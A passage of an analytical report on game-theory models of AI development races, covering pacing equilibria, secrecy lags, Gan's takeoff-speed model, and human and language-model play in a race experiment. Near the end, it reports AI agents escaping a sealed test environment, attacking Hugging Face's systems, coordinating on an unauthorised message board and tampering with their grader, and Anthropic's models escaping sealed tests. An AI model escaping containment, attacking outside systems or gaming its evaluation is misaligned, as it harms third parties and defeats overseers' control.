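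For language models, even the comparisons can change with the model and the prompt. Newer models in *CoopEval* defected where GPT-4o often cooperated, and one extra consideration in the prompt changed how long GovSim's lakes survived. Instructions also matter, because a model told to maximise its own points is playing the textbook game, while one deployed by a company has whatever goals its training and user have given it. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that models may play the prisoner's dilemma well because it is so common in their training text. A fishery with unfamiliar rules, where the stock responds late and the agents have to discover the threshold, would better test whether models can maintain a resource that can collapse.

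## When would competing AI developers slow down without a government?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard. Their September follow-up, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), examines when firms that care only about profit would hold AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. This section starts with the follow-up because it is closer to the games in this report.

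### A race against a moving threshold

At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total development so far, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the probability of disaster per unit of time, stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't make existing capability safe, so firms that have passed the threshold remain in danger until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

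If a firm has capability A and its rival has A′, the firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′), with α > β > 0.

Racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's profit shrink at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and that firms discount the future at a rate r of 3 per unit of time, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hazard jumps to a fixed level λ as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. (If the hazard rises with distance, they use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms.)

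Firm values here are multiples of current profit. If both firms pace forever, profits grow at 0.5 and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400. If both race forever, profits grow at 1, but the hazard λ acts like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ). That is 0.417 at a hazard of 0.4, 0.385 at 0.6 and 0.345 at 0.9.

### Three regions

Fudenberg and Koh compare a strategy of always racing with a pacing strategy and find which of them is a Markov-perfect equilibrium at each level of risk:

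| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the hazard below which a firm would abandon pacing and race forever. When both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own development and regains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. Each firm therefore gives up a net (1 − g)(α − β) to avoid the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than this loss, even a mutual race is worth more to each firm than pacing. Neither firm can then deter the other from racing, because the worst it can do in response is race too.

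The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows. A leader that slows alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, so the cutoff is (1 − g)α. Above it, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. This holds only for a firm that is ahead, because if two firms are level and one slows, the other becomes the frontier and the danger is as great as before.

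Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down first if it expects the other to race regardless. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, and a leader at the threshold is 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader paces and the rival races, the leader gets a short period of greater safety but loses its lead after 0.2 units of time. If the two then race, the leader's payoff from slowing down is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader a payoff of about 0.370, so slowing down is better than racing from the start.

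We would expect a firm in this middle region to answer as Hassabis did in January, but a firm for which pacing was the only equilibrium might give the same answer.

### How firms that only look at the state can pace

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and firms pace when they are level at the threshold. They don't have to remember who broke an agreement. If one of two level firms starts racing, the other falls behind and races too, so the deviator never builds a lead. The result is a mutual race, which is worth less than pacing whenever the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

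In the fishery with fixed payoffs, fleets without a memory always overfished, and grim trigger rescued them. Here it widens nothing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, with both firms racing forever after any departure, sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing. For the profits above, that is the same lower cutoff again. (They assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, so that a firm would really carry out the threat.)

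Memory does make a riskier kind of cooperation possible. If r + λ is below α, which it isn't in the example, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and waiting. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they risk disaster, so an agreement can benefit both developers without being safe.

Patience also matters less than in the fishery. With a constant hazard, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate r, because slowing down changes the growth of profits and the hazard from the same moment. If the hazard rises with distance, more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race, which favours pacing.

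If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they would have to pause until the threshold caught up, earning flat profits while still facing the hazard. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, they prefer to race forever. In the example, this distance is about 0.019 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.062 at 0.9, so they would pause for at most 0.04 and 0.12 units of time, respectively. As with a badly depleted fish stock, firms that could have sustained restraint from the beginning may be unable to do so once they have gone too far.

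### When progress is hidden

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Real developers train and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L. A model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only L units of time after it is developed.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, it races as well, but by then the deviator is (1 − g)L ahead, and with both firms at full speed the rival can never close the gap. Suppose the hazard is constant, and let

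- a = r − α + βg + λ, so that 1/a is the value of racing against a rival that paces forever;
- b = r − α + β + λ, so that 1/b is the value of racing against a rival that races from the start.

The value of racing in secret is then an average of the two:

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b.

A longer lag gives more weight to 1/a, the larger value. Pacing survives if B(L) is at most the value of pacing, which is 0.400 in the example.

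| | Hazard 0.6 | Hazard 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing if the rival reacts at once | 0.385 | 0.345 |
| Value of racing if the rival never reacts | 0.476 | 0.417 |
| Longest lag at which pacing survives | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Deviator's lead at that lag | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Extra profit from that lead | 4.5% | 36% |

At a hazard of 0.6, a firm will break the agreement for a lead that raises its profit by about 5%. At 0.9, the lead must be worth seven or eight times as much. At a hazard of 1 or more, the lag makes no difference, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival never reacted.

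The unit of time has no fixed length. If r = 3 stood for a discount rate of 30% a year, one unit would be ten years, the two hazards would be 6% and 9% a year, and the longest lags would be about ten months and six years. These figures only illustrate how steeply the tolerable lag rises with the danger. (The next section turns to Gan's model, which is calibrated.)

The lag results are weaker in one respect than the earlier ones, because Fudenberg and Koh prove them for Nash equilibrium, which can rest on empty threats. But they show that racing is the best response to a detected departure when the hazard stays below (1 − g)α. Visibility makes pacing possible but not certain, because joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard.

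They also assume that a model is harmless until deployment. This is doubtful, since an internal model could be stolen or could cause damage from inside the company. If secret development were itself risky, racing in secret would presumably be less attractive, because the firm would face the danger before it earned anything.

They suggest that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. That would shorten L without requiring anyone to slow down first.

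### If stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops permanently. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits without risk.

If profits take the same form as before and the hazard rises as the technology advances, two firms that can each see when the other stops will both stop when the hazard reaches α. Together they would do better to stop earlier, at α − β. Until then, advancing in step raises both firms' profits faster than it endangers them. After that, each firm continues only because it would gain from being ahead.

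These are the quantities behind the two cutoffs in the later paper, where firms could settle on the better outcome as soon as the hazard justified a joint slowdown. The reason they can't do so here seems to be that stopping is irreversible. If one firm stops at α − β, the other knows that it will never race again and carries on alone until the hazard reaches α. A pause that a firm can end is a threat as well as a concession, and a permanent one is only a concession. (The two models also treat the danger from existing systems differently, so the comparison isn't exact.)

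Firms do stop at α, however, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. It requires firms to learn promptly that a rival has stopped. Suppose instead that they learn this only after a random delay, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster happens. If it is shorter, both firms stop in every equilibrium, though each would like the other to stop first.

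#### When faster news destroys an agreement

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type" and measure trust as the probability that the rival is rational. In this version of their model, both firms would be better off stopping immediately.

Suppose they have agreed to stop on a certain date. A firm can keep its word, or it can race on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. With the numbers above and current profit counted as 1, the payoffs are as follows:

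| | Rival stops as agreed | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Wait for confirmation (average delay 2.5) | 5.00 | 1.18 |
| Wait for confirmation (average delay 2) | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. With a delay of 2.5, a firm that waits loses 5 if the rival has stopped and saves 0.44 if it hasn't. Since 0.09 × 5 is 0.45, slightly more than 0.44, the firm narrowly prefers to keep its word. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 2, the firm loses only 4.55 by waiting when the rival has stopped. Since 0.09 × 4.55 is 0.41, less than 0.44, it waits. The rival reasons the same way, so the agreement fails, and in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster.

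The harm disappears when news travels even faster. Once the average delay is below about 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. So over part of the range, a modest improvement in transparency is worse than none. With enough trust this doesn't happen. The 8% figure is low because racing is so dangerous in the example, and firms that face a smaller hazard would need more trust.

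### When knowing a rival's capability adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents an older model that gives a more pessimistic view of information. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures enmity between teams. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting safety.

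The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead. But the right-hand column shows that when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities as well as their own than if they know only their own.

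Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study information in technology races. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they examine how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. This is close to the question of Armstrong and colleagues, who ask how much safety a competitor will sacrifice to win.

The answers about information differ mainly because firms can do different things with it in each model. In the older model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others. Learning that a rival is close can change how much a team gains by taking a risk, but it can't help the team reward restraint or respond to a breach. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and both firms keep to a safe pace because they expect this response. *Racing to Ruin* lies between the two because firms can respond to news but also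 have a reason to wait for it.

Information about a rival's progress also serves a different purpose from information about its compliance. A leader that knows a rival is six months behind can judge how hard it must push to stay ahead. To tell whether an agreement is holding, it only needs to know whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace. An evaluator could report compliance without revealing progress, for example by confirming only that none of a company's models exceeds the safety threshold. None of these papers tests such a rule, but it might keep most of the benefit of transparency while avoiding the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

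Rivalry also has opposite effects in the two settings. In the older model, more enmity always increases risk. In the newer one, a larger β (each firm suffers more from its rival's progress) lowers the cutoff (1 − g)(α − β) and makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the example lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, and at a hazard of 0.6 the longest tolerable lag rises from 0.09 to about 0.22. When players can respond to each other, rivalry also makes a failure to cooperate worse for them.

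### If racing slowed safety work

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing can reduce the firms' chances of survival but can't slow safety progress, because the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. The model leaves out the possibility that a race draws researchers away from safety work or gives regulators more incidents than they can investigate.

Its formulas nevertheless allow an inference, which Fudenberg and Koh don't draw in these terms. Keep the hazard at 0.6 and change only g:

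| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium strategies at hazard 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Racing only |

Lowering g from 0.5 to 0.3 removes the pacing equilibrium, which disappears once g drops below 0.4. At 0.3, the firms would have to advance more slowly to stay safe, so pacing is worth only 0.370, while mutual racing is still worth 0.385. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing remains an equilibrium after the same fall in g, but the longest tolerable lag shrinks from 0.61 to about 0.12. Slower safety work therefore leaves less room for secrecy even where cooperation continues.

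If a spell of racing did this damage permanently, firms that had slipped into a race by mistake might no longer have any reason to return to pacing. With a constant hazard, that prospect doesn't deter a firm that plans to race forever, since g doesn't affect the value of such a race. Damage added nothing to grim trigger in the donation game for a similar reason. The prospect could deter firms if the hazard rises with the distance between the frontier and the threshold, since slower safety work would then make the race itself more dangerous.

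Some racing could also raise g, if more capable systems speed up safety research. A model with a fixed g would then make pacing look better than it is.

### Two firms that know the odds and care only about profit

If a third developer never slowed down, the other two would be in the same position as a leader that slows alone. Their restraint would remove the hazard only until the third developer passed them, and they would give up growth in the meantime. An agreement among some developers can therefore work only while its members are ahead, unless the hazard is so high that a developer would benefit from slowing alone. A larger agreement also has more members that could race in secret.

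Both firms in the model know the hazard and the threshold. Suppose instead that one firm believes the hazard is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.4. The less worried firm values a race at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races whatever its rival does. Firms will pace only if even the least worried one believes the hazard is above the lower cutoff. Agreeing on evidence about the danger may therefore be as important as agreeing on a speed.

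Doubt about where the threshold lies would also make restraint harder, as it did in the climate experiments, because each firm could argue that a little more capability was probably still safe. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival states, shows that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all widens the range of conditions in which a mutual pause is rational, because neither side is sure there is a race to win. A smaller advantage for the winner has the same effect.

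In a disaster, these firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also took the harm to society into account. In the example, a firm that counted that harm as equal to half of its own remaining profits would treat a hazard of 0.6 as though it were 0.9. The longest lag at which firms could sustain pacing would then rise from 0.09 to 0.61, even though they would still be counting only a tiny fraction of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

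## How much does rivalry speed AI developers up, and which rules would slow them?

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when developers would race, but not how many months racing saves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives durations and probabilities of catastrophe for a similar race. The paper covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Based on that assumption, the model implies that if a common rule held all three to the pace that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 5.8%.

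Each developer decides once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a developer that moves faster knows less about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But a slower developer spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it.

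A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership. A developer that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

If every developer spends x% of its computing power on research, the takeoff period lasts

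12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(50/x)) months.

The racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research. The 69 months correspond to a share of only 0.06%, about 1/800 as much. That is still less than four times as long as the racing developers take, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and because quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the pace.

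### What a month's delay costs a developer

Suppose all three developers are racing and one considers arriving a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait reduces the value of its expected payoff by 0.25%. The delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B and the developer's expected payoff is 2B, this reduces the expected payoff by another 2.5%.

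In return, waiting reduces only the third of the danger that comes from the developer's own research. Waiting a month is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three developers would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the whole period) by at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, all three arrive together, so nobody's odds change, and the group counts the whole hazard. A month's delay is then worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.0025.

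In general, N racing developers speed up until one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by

r + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)κπ,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Here the three terms are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.075. The first is plain discounting, which a common rule would leave in place. The second exists because each developer ignores the hazard it imposes on the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The third comes from the contest for the prize.

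The table shows what happens when the model leaves out one of these forces or both. (The 37 months are calculated from the formula above.)

| Forces at work besides discounting | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
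| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 5.8% depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The two shares differ so much because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it causes behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large.

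Gan also reworked the model so that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. At this lower level of risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the difference than the contest, on average.

### A speed the model assumes

None of this shows that rivalry would produce an 18-month takeoff. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes developers spend 50% of their computing power on research. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only a small part of that speed, so the contest has to account for the rest.

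Developers might race for other reasons, such as thinking the danger is small, and this method would attribute the effects of those reasons to the contest too. Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past a research share of 50%, even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

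The results also depend on κ, which sets how decisive the contest is. If the contest were half as decisive, developers would spend 8% on research and take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend the maximum of 95% and finish in under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. Slowing down helps only because safety knowledge accumulates over time, at a rate that Gan fitted to another judgment in the same scenario. Without this learning, extra months would only add exposure to risk, and even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down.

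The more serious limit for explaining how cooperation survives is that each developer chooses its speed once, so it can't respond to what the others do. The following payoffs, calculated from Gan's formulas in units of B, show what this leaves out. Each developer either keeps to the common pace or races at 50%.

| | Both rivals keep to the common pace | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| This developer keeps to the common pace | 1.59 | 0.34 |
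| This developer races | 2.24 | 0.48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in the same order as the fishing fleets' 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, which is correct if developers can't react to each other. But a developer that breaks away earns 2.24 only if its rivals stay slow until the end. If they noticed early and raced too, its payoff would fall towards 0.48, far below the 1.59 it gave up. The threat of this response can keep Fudenberg and Koh's firms to a safe pace.

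The model also leaves out trust that racing could deplete. In the model, breaking a pledge doesn't make the next one harder to agree on, and racing doesn't weaken the institutions that might have restrained it. If this damage does occur, the model understates the harm from racing.

### More developers

With two developers instead of three, each spends 11% of its computing power on research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Each new developer is another rival from whom the others could take the prize, and its arrival means that each developer takes into account a smaller share of the total hazard.

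These figures assume that each developer brings its own computing power, but that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, competitive pressure is greatest with three developers and weakens beyond that. Research shares can then fall as more developers join, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

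*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines market structure. In its model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources are fixed, so an extra firm splits them further without adding any. They find that this shifts resources from safety to speed and increases the risk. Both models imply that fragmentation is dangerous, although they make opposite assumptions about what a new firm adds.

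The second model also has a critical number of firms. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when there are fewer firms than this and a negative one when there are more, but firms race even then. Presumably a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the others' work, much as a fleet that holds back during a fishing rush saves no fish. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

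Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. Gan's model can't be used to judge whether mergers would be worth their other drawbacks, because it has no prices and no consumers who gain or lose.

### Four ways to slow a race

Gan's results allow a rough comparison of different rules:

| Rule | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
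| None | 50% | 75% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% | 35% for the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, with speed left free | 75% | 54% |
| A common pace that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common pace with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

A developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of the shortfall arises because its rivals cause two thirds of the hazard, not because of how they respond. The formulas put the chance of catastrophe at 61% if the rivals carry on exactly as before, and at 57% here, where they slow down somewhat. If the prize were smaller relative to B, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

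Auditing safety doesn't remove the reason to race. When safety research improves, another month of delay prevents less harm, so developers move faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Gan concludes from this that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed.

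That criticism is narrower than it sounds. If audits somehow caused a fivefold increase in safety work, they would reduce the risk more than one developer's near-total halt would. With the same increase and all developers moving at the same pace, the risk would be 4.1%. Audits might also help by showing developers how fast their rivals are moving, but this has no effect in a model where developers don't respond to each other.

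If all developers kept to the pace that gives a 5.8% chance of catastrophe, the takeoff period would end more than four years later, and capability research would nearly halt in the meantime. A delay of up to a year is easier to imagine, but in the model it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also finds that open publication would slow developers to the unrestricted common pace without any rule about speed. If every developer published every capability finding immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and add to the danger everyone faces in the same proportion. A developer would therefore weigh the advantages and disadvantages of speed just as the group does.

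In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing a rival's capability could make teams take more risks. Publication works differently because it gives rivals the capability itself as well as knowledge of it. But Gan's result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

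### When people play the race

The developers in these models calculate their best choice, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

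From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

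Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each on average. If they always choose Unsafe, they earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, provided they escape a setback. With a maximum risk of p, this is worth 68(1 − p), which is less than 59 when

p > 1 − 59/68 ≈ 13%.

In the 10% treatment there is no dilemma, because two reckless players earn 61 each, slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% they earn only 27 each and at 90% only 7, so both would gain by being careful together. But each is still tempted to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so that choice is worth about 99.

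Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% treatment and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% treatments. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and its difference from the others is small considering how much more an Unsafe pair stood to lose at 60%.

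The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the conditional cooperation that people show in other repeated games.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe choice. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move, and then only barely (p = 0.048). If the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, being further behind was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

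In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer ruins all three. In the experiment, a setback affects only the earnings of the player who suffers it. Only winners and tied players can have a setback, so coming second protects a player from one, which it would not do in a shared catastrophe. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people hold back when their conduct damages something they share. It also can't show how much rivalry itself speeds people up, because every participant had a rival.

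### When language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared 420 records of the models' play with 340 records of human play. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

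Most of the models were also more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the humans, while every record of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its average of 33% suggests that it played Unsafe in the 10% treatment and Safe in the other two. Given the 13% threshold, those choices give the highest payoffs to two players who can count on each other to do the same, and each model was playing against a copy of itself.

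The models responded differently to falling behind. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders chose Unsafe 20% of the time and players in last place 33%. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place, 63% to 50%. The researchers suspect this reversal occurs partly because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time, whatever its position. Changing the executive's described appetite for risk from lowest to highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

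The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of competitors grew, though Gan's theory might suggest they would. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is weak evidence against the theory, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

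A model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that is not one of the seven, on the rules and the state of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but without giving them the same test, we can't tell whether a low rate of Unsafe choices comes from weighing the risk or from preferring an option labelled "Safe".

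## What have frontier AI developers done to build or damage the basis for cooperation?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-seeking firms can hold AI development to a safe pace if each soon sees what the other is doing and expects it to respond. Real developers have to create both conditions themselves. During 2026 they signed letters, made and revised pledges, gave some outsiders access, and delayed some training runs. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know which of these were mere statements, which were promises and which were actual restraint, and whether anyone outside the company had checked.

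| Shared resource | What would count as defection |
|---|---|
| Confidence that rivals keep safety pledges | Breaking a pledge, or dropping it once it becomes costly |
| Public and government trust in the industry | Careless work that leads to an incident, or hiding one |
| Evaluators' ability to see inside companies | Restricting access, suppressing findings or punishing staff who talk to evaluators |
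| Time for safety work | Advancing capabilities faster than safeguards can follow |

Time for safety work is the closest of these shared resources to a fish stock, because any company that builds a more capable system leaves every safety researcher and regulator less time to prepare for the next one. Evaluators' attention is also limited, since a few small groups do most of the evaluation work and OpenAI and Anthropic want some of the same groups. Trust is a shared resource only if one company's breach makes people doubt the other companies.

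### A weaker pledge and a swarm of agents

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. It had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

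Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for the change, because in it a firm that is level with its rival makes nobody safer by slowing down alone. But the new pledge depends on Anthropic's lead, not on how its rivals behave, so it gives them no reason to hold back. If a rival raced and closed the gap, the pledge would no longer bind Anthropic. Other developers have also seen Anthropic drop a safety promise that might have slowed it down, and they may find the next promise harder to believe.

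In July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The law firm Holland & Knight, in a guide to pacing agreements, reports that hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. That model did harm without being deployed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model does no harm until its developer deploys it.

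*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models, like OpenAI's, had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the real systems of outside organisations. Nobody at either company chose these outcomes, so they aren't defections in the way overfishing is, but like an accident at a chemical plant, they may show that a company took too little care.

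### What the companies said and signed

Also in July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, and wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

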